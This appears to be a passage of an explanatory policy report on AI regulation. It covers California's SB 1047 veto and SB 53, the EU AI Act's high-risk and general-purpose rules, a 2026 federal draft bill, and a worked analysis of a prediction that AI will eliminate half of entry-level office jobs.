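Supporters of SB 1047 were mostly concerned with transformative AI, and wanted duties in place before anyone built a model that could cause mass casualties. Newsom responded partly with near-term concerns. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

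Lawmakers can judge many present harms by how people use a model, but this works poorly for a model that can help make a weapon, because the developer may not know who the dangerous user is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, agreed with the governor that the central question was whether to require developers to build the most capable models safely, or to let them build unsafe ones and restrict their use afterwards. Newsom also objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones and escape the law, and people who fear catastrophe should take that objection seriously. He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

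Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to a California Senate press release. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group's report mostly agreed with the policies Newsom had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. SB 53 followed the report.

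SB 53 drew support from both conversations. Its supporters included labour and civil society groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law but did not expect progress towards powerful AI to pause until Washington reached agreement. Technology companies opposed the bill less loudly than they had opposed SB 1047. Wide support required concessions, and amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept confidential companies' assessments of the models they use internally.

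Ball changed sides for reasons that had little to do with doubting AI. He told Wiblin in 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. By then o1 had met his condition for reconsidering. He was still wary of premature rules, but he thought measures such as transparency and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which Ball had disliked. He would rather select companies by their research spending. But a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the companies it covers must publish documents than when they must meet a legal standard before releasing a product. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

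In effect, SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own if-then commitments, since a large developer that breaks its published plan can face a penalty. The developer can still change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

The provision most useful for early warning requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models that nobody outside the company has used, and to send summaries to the state, normally every three months. This requirement looks sensible after METR's findings at Anthropic, although the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk, not the pace of research.

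### Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union put both conversations into one law, the AI Act of 2024, but gave them separate chapters.

One set of rules in the Act covers high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design it so that a person can oversee it. National authorities do most of the enforcement. These are near-term rules because the duties depend on what people use the system for, so even a very simple program can fall under them.

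The other set covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. A code of practice explains the duties in more detail. Williams and Freund trace its approach partly to the safety policies that AI companies had written for themselves.

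The more speculative rules, those for general-purpose models, took effect first. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

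The delay suggests that near-term rules are not always easier to write. One office can supervise the few large companies that build the most advanced models, but thousands of companies make or use hiring and credit software, and each industry needs its own standards. The reasons for the delay were largely administrative, which also undermines the complaint that Europe neglected present harms because it was thinking about superintelligence.

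### Federal bills in autumn 2026

Congress was considering rules of its own in autumn 2026. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there confidentially. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because it did not require model evaluators to be licensed.

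SB 1047 would have required developers not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to prove its case, and to a higher standard. The word "imminent" suits a danger that officials can already observe, but the best evidence of danger from transformative AI is likely to be a forecast, and a judge might reasonably refuse to call a danger imminent based on a forecast.

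The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. California's law yields to federal law that overrides it, so a broad clause could have ended the reports on internal use without replacing them. Lawfare similarly objects to government review that concentrates on deployment, because some of the most serious risks may come from what companies do with models internally.

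Sanders' promised ban on superintelligence belongs entirely to the conversation about transformative AI. Its supporters would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a company to know when it was about to break the law. They would also need a way to enforce the ban abroad, since a ban in one country might only change who builds superintelligence.

### A worked example: half of entry-level office jobs

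In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Others have restated this as a prediction that AI *will* do so within five years. This economic prediction depends on evidence from both conversations.

An adviser first has to settle what the claim means. An employer can remove a job by dismissing someone or by not hiring the next graduate, and a count of dismissals would miss the jobs that were never filled. "Half" may refer to the number of jobs in 2025 or to the number there would have been without AI. If AI removes 50 junior jobs and creates 30 different ones, the claim may be true of the old jobs but wrong as a description of young people's chances of finding work.

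Once the adviser has chosen a definition, they can check each year whether jobs are falling fast enough to halve in five years. At a steady rate, that would take a fall of about 13 percent a year. Of every 100 jobs, 87 would remain after one year, 76 after two, 66 after three, 57 after four and 50 after five. The American payroll study described earlier also found a fall of 13 percent, but over nearly three years, and only relative to less exposed occupations. If that pace continued, about a fifth of the jobs would disappear in five years.

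These figures can show whether the losses have followed the predicted path so far, but not whether they will keep following it. Employers may keep most of their juniors while AI's work still needs checking, then quickly stop hiring them once it doesn't. So neither a mild figure for 2027 nor a bad one would settle whether the claim is true.

| Part of the claim | What would settle it | What it justifies now |
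|---|---|---|
| Entry-level office jobs are disappearing | Payroll records by age and occupation | Better and faster data; help for young people in the occupations where jobs have fallen |
| AI is the cause | Comparisons between similar firms that adopted AI at different times | Research, and access to company records for the people doing it |
| AI will soon do junior work without constant checking | Tests on real office work, and forecasts with stated probabilities | Regular testing; a plan for large job losses, ready but not yet in force |
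| Employers will reorganise around it within five years | Surveys and records of how firms actually use AI | Training that remains useful if they are slower |

Some legislators have worked on the first two parts. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. The reports would also cover jobs left unfilled, which matters because most entry-level jobs may disappear this way. But the reports would rely on companies' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones and are easier to distort than payroll records.

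For the parts that depend on future capability, the government could pass a law that takes effect only if job losses appear. American states already pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when their unemployment rate passes a set level. A similar law could take effect if young people's employment in exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations and the fall lasted two quarters. This would avoid much of the trouble Anthropic had with its thresholds, because the trigger would be something that has already happened to people, and a statistics office could measure it without a company's permission. It would be too slow if half the jobs disappeared within a year, so officials would also need to follow tests of how well AI does office work.

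The claim does not yet justify closing accountancy courses, replacing the benefits system or stopping the sale of office software, because each would be damaging if the five-year date turned out to be wrong. It also does not justify waiting until 2030 for proof, because a graduate who cannot find a first job in 2026 needs help whether or not the prediction comes true.

### What to ask about such a claim

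An adviser can put the same questions to other claims about AI, including those about weapons, growth or a race with China:

- **Which systems is it about?** A claim about a product on sale needs a test of that product, and a claim about a system nobody has built needs a forecast. "Whoever wins AI wins" could be about either, so an official should ask which before spending money on it.
- **What would someone count, and by when?** If no result before a stated date could count against the claim, it cannot justify a policy with a fixed deadline.
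- **How old is the evidence, and what did it measure?** A benchmark score shows what a model can do in a test, whereas a payroll record shows what happened to workers. Either may describe a model that people have stopped using.
- **How probable is it, and what would change that estimate?** "Possible" can mean 1 percent or 40 percent. A speaker who will not give even a rough range should at least be able to name an event that would make them more or less confident.
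- **Who could check it?** Some of the best evidence about AI research is inside the companies. If outsiders cannot see it, the first measure to recommend may be access.
- **What does the policy cost if the claim is false?** Publishing a safety plan costs little. Restricting who may own a technology costs far more, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay Narayanan and Kapoor point out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The stronger the measure, the better the evidence should be.
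- **How long would people need to respond?** If hospitals need 18 months to replace their software and the warning is likely to come 7 months ahead, they have to begin before anyone is sure.
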